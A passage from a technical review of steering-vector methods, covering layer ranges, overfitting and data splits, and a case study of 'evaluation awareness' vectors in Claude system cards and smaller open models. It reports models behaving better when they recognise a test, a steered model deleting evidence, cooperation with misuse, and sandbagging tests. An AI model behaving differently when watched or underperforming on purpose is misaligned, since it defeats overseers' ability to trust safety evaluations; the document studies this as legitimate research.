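They rescale the vector at each layer to length one and use the same strengths for all seven configurations. For text from UniAR, the strength goes up to 100 at each layer, so the total push is at most 100 for a single layer, 400 for a range of four, and 3,600 for every layer. They chose this limit so that the highest strengths just broke the output when applied to the middle range. A single layer gets only a quarter of that range's total, so it may never have reached its best strength, while steering every layer probably went far past its best strength. The ranges had a greater effect, as expected if the pushes add up across layers and each layer gets the same strength, but this isn't evidence that a range would work better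 at equal total strength.

Zeng and colleagues also used ranges because they wanted to know at what depth text and images share directions, which steering all the layers at once can't show. In all three models, vectors from text worked best on images when applied to the middle range of layers. Vectors from images worked best on text when applied to the early range in UniAR and the late range in the other two models.

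A first requirement for a fair comparison is to match the total push, counting each vector's length:

$$S = \sum_{\ell} |\alpha_\ell|\,\lVert v_\ell \rVert$$

Equal values of $S$ are only a starting point, because the vectors may point in different directions and the layers respond to them. It is better to search for the best strength separately at each width, up to strengths where the text starts to break down. The experimenter can then compare the widths at the same level of fluency. Each width should get the same number of attempts, since more attempts give more chances of a lucky result.

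### Strength and coherence

Zeng and colleagues measured how the target concept and the quality of the output change as steering gets stronger. One judge model compared a steered output with an unsteered one and picked the one that showed more of the target concept. A second rated each steered text for fluency without being given the prompt or the strength. In text, the concept was most often recognisable at about 40 per cent of the maximum strength. Fluency had fallen to about three quarters of its unsteered level by that point and collapsed beyond it. Images could be steered more strongly with less loss of quality. At 60 per cent of the maximum, the concept score had reached over 90 per cent of its peak and coherence was still about 90 per cent of normal.

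The separate fluency score was necessary because the first judge had instructions to ignore quality, so it could count an output that just repeated the trait, such as "happy happy happy", as showing it clearly. An experimenter who relied on the first judge's score alone could choose a strength that produces such output.

No single measure covers all the damage. On Qwen 32B, the perplexity of steered text rose sharply for some behaviours, but Nguyen and colleagues found almost no average change in the model's MMLU score with TopoSteer. Steering that spoils a paragraph can leave short multiple-choice answers intact. Perplexity can miss damage too, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can score as fluent. Riedler and colleagues' count of repeated sequences detects this repetition but misses other problems. A person also checked 50 of their steered answers to ambiguous questions from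 each model against the pictures. For each model, between 9 and 16 of these answers correctly covered several people or objects but got facts about them wrong. They didn't run this check on unsteered answers, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes came from steering.

A sensible test of a steering vector includes at least one measure of the behaviour, one of the quality of longer text and one of general ability. These measures matter even more when the vector is applied over a range of layers than at a single layer, because a per-layer strength of 0.6 looks modest but adds up to 3 over five layers.

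### When a range is worth trying

A range is most promising when steering one layer can't produce enough of the behaviour without damaging the text, since steering gradually over several layers may do less harm. It can also help when the best layer is uncertain. On Llama 8B, Nguyen and colleagues got scores of 80.0, 83.8 and 85.8 from steering one, two and three layers picked at random from the middle third, against 77.6 without steering. The strength also grew with the number of layers, but the result is still good for a method that requires no layer selection. On Qwen 3B, the same approach lowered the score from 64.3 to 63.9, 62.0 and 61.6, so it isn't a safe default.

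Another option is to choose several layers separately for each input. W2S-Multi does this by learning from labelled questions which layers to steer for a given prompt. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with TopoSteer. Averaged over one, two and three layers, W2S-Multi scored 81.3 and TopoSteer 78.9, but W2S-Multi had slightly higher perplexity and took nearly twice as long to run. More than half of the total gain came from Qwen 3B, where TopoSteer's original score does badly, and there was no gain on Llama 3B.

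Testing every combination of layers is rarely practical. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, but only 30 blocks of three consecutive layers. The easiest approach is to find the best single layer, then try blocks of three and five layers around it, dividing the strength by the number of layers before adjusting it. If the behaviour gets weaker as the block widens, it makes sense to try a lower strength before rejecting the range, because excessive strength and a badly chosen layer can look the same when only one strength is tested.

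## Keeping extraction, selection and evaluation data apart

A steering vector nearly always scores better on the examples used to compute it than on new ones. The layer and strength that score best on a set of questions also usually owe part of their score to chance, so they tend to do worse on new questions. Measuring a vector properly therefore takes three separate sets of examples: extraction data to compute it, selection data to choose its settings, and evaluation data to test it once every setting is fixed.

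### How an average overfits

A mean difference can overfit even though computing it involves no training. Each extraction example is included in the average, so part of its agreement with the average comes from its own contribution.

Suppose the pair differences $\delta_i$ are independent, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of $N$ of them. The dot product $\delta \cdot v$ measures how far a pair difference points along the vector. For a pair $j$ from the extraction data, its expected value is

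$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_j \cdot v] = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta_j\rVert^2 + \frac{N-1}{N}\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance, summed over all the numbers in an activation. A new pair has no share in the average, so its expected value is only $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The extra term $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$ is overfitting.

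This example uses activations of 4,096 numbers, each with variance 1, and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 16$. The last column shows approximately how well the vector matches the true direction $\mu$.

| Pairs | Extraction example | New example | Cosine similarity of $v$ and $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98 | 16 | 0.40 |
| 250 | 32 | 16 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 0.89 |

With 50 pairs, the vector looks six times better on the extraction examples than it is. If the positive and negative examples didn't differ systematically ($\mu = 0$), the extraction examples would still average 82, with a typical spread of about 9. All 50 pairs would point along the vector even though it represents nothing, while new pairs would point along it or against it equally often.

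Real activations are not so evenly spread. Some directions vary far more than others, and many of the numbers rise and fall together. The formula still holds, but the ratio of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ to $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, which is 256 in this example, may be very different. Some results by Braun allow a rough estimate. He computed vectors from random subsets of 500 pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500, using Llama 2 and 36 datasets. For most datasets, subsets of 100 pairs reached a cosine similarity above 0.9. If the ratio is $r$, the expected similarity between a subset of $n$ pairs and the full set is about

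$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r/500}{1 + r/n}}$$

which gives 0.9 at $n = 100$ when $r$ is about 31. Most of these datasets should therefore have a ratio below 31. With 250 pairs, an extraction example would then score at most about 12 per cent higher than a new one. With 50 pairs, the excess could still be 60 per cent.

Classifiers can overfit much more than averages can. Braun also fitted a linear discriminant to 500 positive and 500 negative activations, then plotted the same 1,000 activations along it. The two groups didn't overlap, even for a dataset that was hard to steer. But with 4,096 numbers per activation and only 1,000 examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups, even randomly assigned ones. Plotting new activations along the same discriminant would show how much of the separation is real.

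### Choosing settings on the evaluation questions

Suppose steering has no effect at any of a model's 32 layers, and the model gives the target answer to half of all possible questions. On a sample of 50 questions, its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. If the 32 scores were independent, the highest would average about 65 per cent. Trying four strengths at each layer would raise that average to about 68 per cent.

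In practice, the scores aren't independent, because every layer is tested on the same questions and neighbouring layers behave alike, so the real inflation is smaller. It also shrinks as questions are added. With 500 questions, the best of 32 independent scores would average about 55 per cent.

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer for CAA using the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour on which they reported its results. The vector was not extracted from these questions, but the choice of layer depended on them. This probably affected the results only slightly, because all seven behaviours peaked at similar layers, so the choice rested on 350 questions rather than 50. Tan, Chanin and colleagues later selected the layer on separate data and arrived at the same one for the smaller Llama 2 (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024).

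Ye and colleagues measure this kind of luck more directly. Their main scores come from a search that used the evaluation questions. As a check, they randomly split those questions into validation and test parts five times, each time choosing the layers and strength on the validation part and scoring them on the test part. The table shows how far two sources of vectors beat the weakest source, the average over an answer without its prompt.

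| Source, read at the last token | Model | Lead, best of the search | Lead, separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Llama | 0.217 | 0.198 |
| Prompt only | Qwen | 0.313 | 0.287 |
| Prompt only | Gemma | 0.305 | 0.281 |
| Instruction, examples and half-finished reply | Llama | 0.270 | 0.253 |
| Instruction, examples and half-finished reply | Qwen | 0.447 | 0.414 |
| Instruction, examples and half-finished reply | Gemma | 0.344 | 0.320 |

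The leads shrink by 6 to 9 per cent, which doesn't change Ye and colleagues' conclusion. The individual scores may have shrunk more, because each lead is the difference between two scores, and any inflation they share cancels out. Part of the drop in the leads may also come from choosing the settings on fewer questions. All five splits reuse the same pool of questions, so they don't test whether the result would hold for a different kind of question.

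### A sound protocol

A careful test of a steering vector could go like this:

1. Sort the examples into groups that share a topic, a template or a source. Put each group entirely into the extraction, selection or evaluation data.
2. Compute the candidate vectors from the extraction data alone.
3. Use the selection data to choose the readout, the calculation, the layer or layers and the strength, including a limit on how much the text may deteriorate.
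4. Write down the settings, then run the evaluation data once.
5. Put random vectors through the same search and the same evaluation.
6. Report how many inputs moved the wrong way as well as the average effect.

If the experimenter changes a setting because the result in step 4 is disappointing, the evaluation data has become selection data, so the next attempt needs new evaluation questions.

Tan and colleagues used 40 per cent of each dataset for extraction, 10 per cent for selection and 50 per cent for evaluation. Evaluation sensibly gets the largest share, because vectors of this kind improve little after the first hundred or so pairs, while adding evaluation questions keeps making the result more precise.

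Grouping matters because questions from one template are not independent. Suppose each template adds its own quirk to every pair difference, and the quirks have a covariance matrix $T$. If an experimenter splits questions from $G$ templates at random, each template appears in both the extraction and the evaluation data. For an evaluation question, the expected dot product is then

$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(T)}{G}$$

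This has the same form as the earlier formula, with the number of templates in place of the number of pairs. If 20 templates account for a tenth of the variance in the 4,096-number example, evaluation questions from those templates average about 36, however many questions each template supplies, while questions from new templates average 16.

Random vectors show how much of an effect comes from merely disturbing the model. In Kirtane and Huang's multilingual tests, even random vectors raised accuracy slightly. Each random vector should have the same length as the real one and go through the same search, because choosing the best of 32 layers will inflate a random vector's result too.

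A better control swaps the positive and negative examples in a randomly chosen half of the pairs, recomputes the vector and rescales it to the original length. This largely cancels the behaviour's contribution to the vector but leaves noise with the same structure as in the real one. If the positive and negative examples did not really differ, the real vector would have a one in 20 chance of beating all 19 of 19 such controls.

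### What a random split cannot catch

Separate data protects only against quirks that differ between the sets. If the answer showing the behaviour begins with "Yes" in all three sets, a vector that merely makes the model say "Yes" will pass the test.

Let $b$ be the average difference due to the behaviour and $c$ the average difference due to the word "Yes", so that the vector approaches $b + c$ as the number of pairs grows. Suppose the two are perpendicular, with $\lVert b\rVert^2 = 4$ and $\lVert c\rVert^2 = 12$. The expected dot product with a new pair difference depends on where the new question comes from:

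| Evaluation questions | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour always calls for "Yes" | $\lVert b\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2$ | 16 |
| Answers contain neither word | $\lVert b\rVert^2$ | 4 |
| Behaviour always calls for "No" | $\lVert b\rVert^2 - \lVert c\rVert^2$ | −8 |

A random split would give 16, although only a quarter of that comes from the behaviour. If the wording is reversed, the same vector points the wrong way. More extraction data doesn't help, because it shrinks the sampling error $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$ towards zero but leaves $\lVert c\rVert^2$ unchanged.

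Balanced extraction pairs remove this difference from the vector. Checking whether similar differences remain requires evaluation questions in which the suspected feature is missing or reversed, with each kind scored separately. This only works for features the experimenter has thought of, so including questions that someone else wrote for another purpose also helps.

### Forty datasets and two models

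Tan and colleagues tested CAA on far more behaviours than Panickssery and colleagues had, and looked at individual inputs as well as averages. They used 40 datasets, most of which contained 1,000 questions written by a language model about personality, beliefs and attitudes to AI. They used the selection data to choose which layer to steer in each model, layer 13 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

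For each question, they measured steerability, the slope that Gadgil and colleagues later used to compare layers. It is the rate at which $m$, the log-probability of the target answer minus that of the other answer, rises with steering strength. A positive slope means that steering moves the model towards the behaviour, but doesn't necessarily change the answer. If $m$ rises from −8 to −6, the target answer is still only about 0.2 per cent as likely as the other one.

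For every behaviour, steering moved some inputs in the wrong direction. In several datasets, almost half moved that way, which is about what a vector unrelated to the behaviour would do. For corrigibility, one of the more steerable behaviours, the effects on individual inputs form a single cluster centred on a clearly positive value. In other datasets, such as the one on preferring smaller immediate rewards, the effects tend to form two clusters, one of which is sometimes negative, so the average describes almost none of the inputs.

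Some of the variation between inputs depends on which letter or word marks the behaviour. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and a vector for the model's awareness of being a language model worked better when the answer was A. Most behaviours were easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". These differences appeared even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters and words so that each appeared equally often on the positive side. The letter or word explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others.

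Balancing removes the average difference between the letters from the vector, but later layers can still respond to the vector by favouring one letter. Suppose the vector pushes the model towards the behaviour by $k$ and, through the later layers, towards the letter B by $t$. Steerability is then $k + t$ when B marks the behaviour and $k - t$ when A does. With $k = 1$ and $t = 1.5$, these are 2.5 and −0.5. The average over a balanced evaluation set is 1, even though the vector pushes the model the wrong way on half of the questions. An effect like this would produce two clusters, though it may not be the cause in every dataset that has them. Scoring the A and B questions separately would reveal it.

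Many behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep for the worst datasets and found the same best layer for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer probably isn't the cause. They suggest that the datasets may be poor, the behaviours may not correspond to directions, or one label may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately.

The two models largely agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The rankings were also similar for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Results from one model are therefore a useful guide when choosing a behaviour to steer in another. But all the models answered the same questions in the same format, so the agreement could reflect the questions as much as the behaviours.

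### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues next kept the same questions but changed the text around them. For the belief that humans are not watching, they added "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or the opposite statement, either as the system message or before the user's question. They tested vectors from ordinary prompts on questions with a user instruction for or against the behaviour. They also extracted vectors under a system message that encouraged the behaviour and tested them with a user instruction against it, and did the same with the two reversed. All the vectors for a behaviour had the same length, so length could not explain differences in their effects.

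Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steerability fell on average, particularly for Qwen. The correlation between the two models' steerability across behaviours also fell, to 0.59.

To separate poor transfer from a prompt that makes the model hard to steer with any vector, Tan and colleagues divided the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector extracted with the new prompt:

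$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, \mathcal{D}_B)}{s(v_B, \mathcal{D}_B)}$$

Here $v_A$ comes from the old prompt setting and $v_B$ from the new one, and both steer the model on questions $\mathcal{D}_B$ in the new setting. This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This tendency is still a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

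In the list of added sentences, the one meant to encourage the belief that AI is not an existential threat states that it very likely is. If the experiment used the sentences as listed, it tested the opposite of what this dataset's label suggests, though one dataset in 40 would hardly affect the averages.

### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the extraction data that steering would be unreliable. Braun's thesis covers the work in more detail. For each of 36 datasets, he extracted a vector from 250 pairs on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

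Two measurements of the extraction activations each predicted which datasets would have larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way: how consistently the pair differences point along the vector, and how well the vector separates the positive activations from the negative ones. LayerNavigator adds up essentially the same two measurements to choose a layer.

Both scores are too high because Braun computed them on the examples that produced the vector, but this shouldn't have created the correlation with steering. The formula for the average implies that overfitting multiplies the cosine similarity by about $1 + r/N$, where $r$ is largest when the pairs disagree most. Overfitting therefore raises the scores of bad datasets more than those of good ones, which makes them harder to tell apart.

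Braun also argues that separation predicts steering whichever direction he uses to measure it. This is less convincing, because separation along the linear discriminant did not correlate significantly with separation along the steering vector, and the discriminant had been fitted to the same activations it was separating.

Braun also compared seven kinds of extraction prompt, which combined an answer letter, an instruction and five worked examples in different ways. When the prompts had an instruction but no answer letter, the pair differences agreed closely enough that ten pairs gave almost the same vector as 500. But these vectors steered no better than the others. All the pairs for a behaviour share the same two opposed instructions, so their differences agree whether or not the instructions bring out the behaviour well. A high consistency score is therefore a good sign when comparing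 behaviours with one kind of prompt, but a poor guide to which kind of prompt to use.

The vectors from different prompts had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pointed in very different directions. No kind of prompt was clearly best. The vectors mostly succeeded on the same datasets, but often not on the same questions. The number of failures therefore seems to depend mainly on the behaviour, while which questions fail also depends on the vector. Comparing two vectors for the same behaviour on a few hand-picked examples could be misleading about which is better.

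These measurements need no steered runs, so they are most useful for dropping behaviours early when steering is unlikely to work. However, they come from one layer of one 2023 model, and trying steering on 50 selection questions would be a more direct test.

### Questions from a different source

Hao and colleagues wrote 540 questions that are a harder test because they did not come from the original datasets. They cover nine behaviours: the "Big Five" personality traits, political bias, and three related to safety, including power-seeking. Each behaviour has 30 questions offering a choice and 30 open-ended ones, divided equally between short, medium and long.

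One question on power-seeking asks whether the model would follow human instructions exactly or do what it thinks best. An open-ended question asks whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. These are much closer to ordinary use than a question with two answers marked A and B. Hao and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, then multiplied the two ratings.

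On held-out questions from the original datasets, positive steering had increased the target answers at strengths up to about 2 on Llama 3 8B and about 6 on Llama 3 70B. On the new questions, the combined rating showed no clear advantage for positive strengths over negative ones, with at most a faint upward slope between −2 and 2.

This is a serious warning about held-out questions from the original source, but it doesn't prove that none of the vectors transferred. The published curves average over nine behaviours, which could hide one or two good vectors. Even on the original questions, the peak effect varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Multiplying by coherence can also hide a rise in the behaviour if the text becomes less coherent at the same time. Separate curves for behaviour and coherence would make the failure easier to interpret.

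Most of the steering effect remained after Tan and colleagues' milder changes, but almost none was visible after Hao and colleagues' larger ones. These results are compatible because Tan and colleagues only added a sentence to familiar questions. Testing with a new prompt therefore can't replace testing with new questions.

### From answer letters to free text

Multiple-choice questions are popular because they take little time or money to score. Tan and colleagues relied on them partly because earlier work had found that steering generally affects multiple-choice answers and free text in the same way. Panickssery and colleagues' own results only partly support this. The table compares how the two kinds of score change on the smaller Llama 2 when the steering strength goes from −1 to 1. The multiple-choice scores are probabilities from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 rated the free text from 0 to 10.

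| Behaviour | Change in multiple choice | Change in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | +0.71 | +2.40 |
| Coordination with other AIs | +0.60 | +0.36 |
| Hallucination | +0.51 | +1.24 |
| Refusal | +0.47 | +0.02 |
| Survival instinct | +0.35 | +1.38 |
| Myopic reward | +0.33 | +4.18 |
| Sycophancy | +0.08 | +1.00 |

Every change is positive, so the vectors generally push in the same direction in both formats. But the size of the effect in one format barely predicts its size in the other (rank correlation −0.07). The refusal vector more than doubled the probability of the refusing answer, from 0.42 to 0.89, but raised the free-text rating only from 4.60 to 4.62. Adding the myopic reward vector left the multiple-choice score almost unchanged, at 0.73 compared with 0.75 without steering, but raised the free-text rating from 1.65 to 4.38.

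Seven behaviours are too few for a reliable correlation, and the result might change at other strengths. At a strength of 2, the refusal vector did change at least one reply. Asked about its favourite planet, the model said it had no personal preferences, but with the vector subtracted it chose Earth. Still, anyone who tested this refusal vector only on multiple-choice questions would have expected it to strongly affect free text at a strength of 1, when it had no effect.

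Transfer can also be difficult when steering is used to make a model perform a task without examples. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) extracted vectors from prompts with worked examples of tasks such as finding antonyms or capital cities, then used them in ordinary sentences. Function vectors, which come from selected attention heads, lost accuracy but still helped on every task. In-context vectors, which come from broader differences in activations and are applied to all layers, helped with some tasks and did little or nothing for others.

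The in-context vectors also depended heavily on the examples used to extract them. When Brumley and colleagues changed the examples but kept their number and the steering strength the same, the vectors could differ greatly in how well they turned negative sentences into positive ones. One extraction set may therefore give an unusually good or bad vector by luck. Repeating the whole procedure with several extraction sets shows how typical a vector is, which keeping separate evaluation data does not.

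For a vector meant for conversation, the selection data should also consist of free-text questions. If an experimenter chooses the layer and strength using answer letters and uses free text only in the final evaluation, a poor result could mean either that the vector doesn't transfer or that it needed a different strength. A few dozen free-text selection questions, on topics that don't appear in the evaluation data, are usually enough to distinguish the two.

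## A case in use: vectors for a model's awareness of being tested

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Some models write during a test that they seem to be in one, and they may behave better for that reason. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". To measure its effect, they can extract a vector for "this is a test", subtract it during a safety test, and see whether the model behaves worse.

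The AI company Anthropic has done this with several of its Claude models. It describes the experiments in system cards, the documents it publishes with its models to explain how it tested them.

### Fourteen vectors for one idea

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes 14 vectors. Four come from contrast pairs:

| Contrast | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
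| Fictional or real | "The following is a fictional scenario." | "The following is a real scenario." |
| Hypothetical or current | "The following is a description of a hypothetical situation." | "The following is a description of the current situation." |
| Testing or conversation | "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user." | "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user." |
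| Testing or nothing | A statement that the assistant is undergoing testing, then a greeting from a user | The greeting alone |

The activations are read at the final token, which is the same in both prompts of a pair. But each vector comes from a single pair, so it also reflects incidental differences between those two prompts. In the third pair, for instance, the positive prompt is longer and mentions a simulation.

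The other ten vectors are features from a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic picked four of them because their activity on tests of misbehaviour had increased during training. Their labels are fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. Anthropic found the remaining six less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model said it was being tested.

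Anthropic subtracted the vectors at every token position. It trained the autoencoder on the model's middle layer, but it doesn't report the steering layer or strengths. It adjusted the strengths by hand, looking for the largest visible effect that left the text coherent.

### Less talk of testing, and sometimes worse behaviour

The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model uses tools and has an opportunity to do something wrong, such as falsifying records. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in more than 80 per cent of them that it was being tested, and it never took the opportunity.

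Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less. Subtracting some of them also led it to misbehave, usually in 1 to 5 per cent of the scenarios and at most in 8 or 9 per cent. As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random features from the same autoencoder, which reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and led to no misbehaviour.

The random features had the same length as the ten chosen features. The contrast vectors kept their own, varying lengths, so the random features are a weaker control for them. A contrast vector may have had a large effect only because it was longer.

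In one scenario, the model has been passing a company's techniques to students, and a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused and didn't mention a test. With the testing–conversation vector subtracted, the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that the vector affects more than what the model says about tests. However, the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, because it didn't reason aloud about the deletion, which Anthropic describes as unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios.

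Other tests gave smaller effects. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the unsteered model mentioned testing every time and never misbehaved. Steering produced misbehaviour in one or a few cases. Zero cases out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 per cent, so a single case under steering is weak evidence of an effect. On a test about financial crimes, no vector produced any misbehaviour.

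Anthropic also steered an earlier version of the model, saved partway through training. This version misbehaved more when steered. In some cases it misbehaved more often than the unsteered previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11 per cent of the 100 scenarios. The final version always stayed below that rate. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

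The experiment didn't keep selection and evaluation data fully apart. Anthropic picked the first four features using tests that included the same 100 scenarios, and it mentions no separate prompts for adjusting the strengths. The 8 or 9 per cent figure is also the highest of 14 results, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Ten tries with random features on the same scenarios all scored zero, so the whole effect is unlikely to be luck.

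### The method on later models

Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the 100 in the test, but it did not train a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, on such scenarios. The same kind of steering made Opus 4.5 talk less about being tested but hardly changed its behaviour. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 had learned to behave well whenever it recognised a scenario of this type, and Opus 4.5 had not. This is a guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

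Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives more of the settings, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reuses most of them.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 4 from contrast pairs, 10 features | 4 from contrasting prompts | 3 from contrasting prompts |
| Extraction layer | Middle layer for the features, not stated for the pairs | All layers | All layers |
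| Strength | Not stated | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Controls | 10 random features | Pairs of neutral sentences | Pairs of neutral sentences |
| Version steered | Final and earlier | Not specified for the steering tests | Early |

At a strength of 1, the vector at the middle layer is as long as an average activation there, so at 0.1 it is a tenth as long. The description implies that Anthropic subtracted a vector at every layer, in which case their effects add up. At a strength of 0.1 in a model with 50 layers, equally long vectors that all pointed the same way would total five times the length of an average activation. Real vectors would point in somewhat different directions, and Anthropic doesn't publish the number of layers, so outsiders can't calculate the total. Anthropic found that 0.1 was roughly the highest strength that kept garbled output negligible.

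The neutral pairs are sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Vectors made from these pairs are a better control than vectors of random numbers, because they have the structure of a real difference between two sentences.

On Opus 4.6, only the testing–conversation vector had a moderate effect. It made the model mention testing less and misbehave more in automated audits, in which another model sets up a scenario and scores what happens. The model mostly became more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful system prompts. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed close to zero even when steering made the model mention testing much less. Scores on a biology benchmark didn't change, so Anthropic found no sign that the model had been holding back on it.

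Anthropic then checked whether steering had removed the model's awareness of being tested or only its statements about it. It applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, at 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test. If any of the 50 descriptions mentioned being evaluated, the response counted as showing awareness. Steering nearly eliminated stated awareness, but unstated awareness fell only from very high to fairly high.

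That rule makes it easy for a response to count as aware. If the oracle had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly mentioning evaluation at each of 50 tokens, then $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent, of unaware responses would count as aware. The fall in the share of responses counted as aware is therefore more informative than the share that remained.

For Mythos Preview, an automated pipeline wrote the contrasting prompts. The first vector contrasts agents that do and don't recognise a test, the second contrasts monitored and unmonitored output, and the third contrasts agents that do and don't behave differently when observed. Misbehaviour again increased moderately when these vectors were subtracted. The increase was mostly in cooperation with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 without steering. Anthropic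 also suppressed the same kind of representation when it tested Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos card.

Anthropic reports that stated awareness of being tested is significantly higher in the more recent Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and that the model's activations appear to largely separate tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

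### Format and context in smaller models

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) extracted vectors from six smaller open models using 204 multiple-choice prompts, such as "Are you aware that this is a performance evaluation?" with the options "Yes" and "No". They read the activation at the closing parenthesis of the chosen answer, for example the last character of "(A)", because fixed positions had often landed on padding or end-of-text tokens. The vector at each layer is the mean difference in these activations.

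In the published examples, the positive answer is always "Yes", though its letter varies. If that holds for the whole set, the vector includes a direction for saying yes. Both sides of every pair also contain the same question about being evaluated, so the pairs contrast affirming awareness with denying it, rather than a test with ordinary use.

Singh and Chaudhary then measured how well each layer's vector separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in a different dataset. They steered the four best layers at a strength of −0.6 on 200 prompts that the models had confidently labelled as evaluations, and counted how often the label changed to "deployment". The last column comes from a separate analysis in which the models explained their labels and a larger model sorted the explanations.

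| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Labels changed by steering | Explanations citing format or artificial content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.61 | 17.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 15.5% | 94.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.70 | 23.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 25.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 39.0% | 66.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.73 | 41.0% | 60.0% |

The smallest models almost always cited features such as answer options or made-up names. The largest two more often recognised a known benchmark or inferred the question's purpose from its context. An analysis of input words in the two Phi-3 models fits this pattern. In the smaller model, 5 per cent of the tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the evidence for "evaluation", compared with about 45 per cent in the larger one.

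The shift from format to context is therefore a finding about explanations and input words. Singh and Chaudhary didn't test whether the same shift occurs in the steering vectors, and models don't always explain accurately how they reach an answer.

The steering results are also hard to interpret without random vectors for comparison. Every prompt started with the label "evaluation", so any disturbance strong enough to confuse the model could only raise the count. For the smallest Gemma, the vector may be mostly noise. Its best AUROC was 0.61, at the first layer, and with 100 prompts of each kind, the best of 25 independent layers would reach about 0.58 by chance.

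Rewriting the prompts to resemble real work messages changed 48.2 per cent of the labels on average, compared with 27.0 per cent for steering and about 70.5 per cent for both together. The labels are the model's own descriptions of the prompts, so these figures don't measure whether its behaviour changed.

### Criteria fixed in advance

In 2026, an independent researcher ran a stricter test of behaviour on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find out whether a vector for awareness of being evaluated controls sandbagging, which means deliberately answering worse than one can. The researcher fixed the rule for choosing the layer and the criteria for success before seeing the relevant data.

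Each extraction question appeared in four versions, combining an evaluation or deployment framing with a benchmark or natural format. The two framings differed only by a short phrase, so the effect of format cancelled out in the mean difference. On new questions with the same phrases, the vector at layer 24 separated the framings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99. With new phrases, its AUROC fell to 0.635, no better than the baselines, which included random directions and prompt length. Layer 12 scored 0.898 with new phrases and became the main layer for steering under the rule. The write-up calls it the layer that generalised best, but its table shows a slightly higher score of 0.910 for layer 8.

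Steering counted as a success only if it changed accuracy in the right direction by at least five percentage points and the effect was significant at the 5 per cent level compared with 24 random vectors of the same length. With 24 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04, so the real vector had to outperform all 24.

It failed on 300 questions, where going from a strength of −2 to 2 changed accuracy by 1.8 points, an effect not clearly different from that of random vectors (p = 0.20). At layer 24, accuracy moved by 11.3 points, but in the wrong direction and no further than random vectors moved it. Layer 24 had the best detection score, so someone who steered there without controls might have reported the change as a discovery.

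Despite this result, such vectors may still affect behaviour. A prompt had made the model underperform, so awareness of being tested may have played no part in the underperformance. The steering was also weak. Even at a strength of 2, it barely changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, and the researcher planned to try stronger steering.

### Competing explanations

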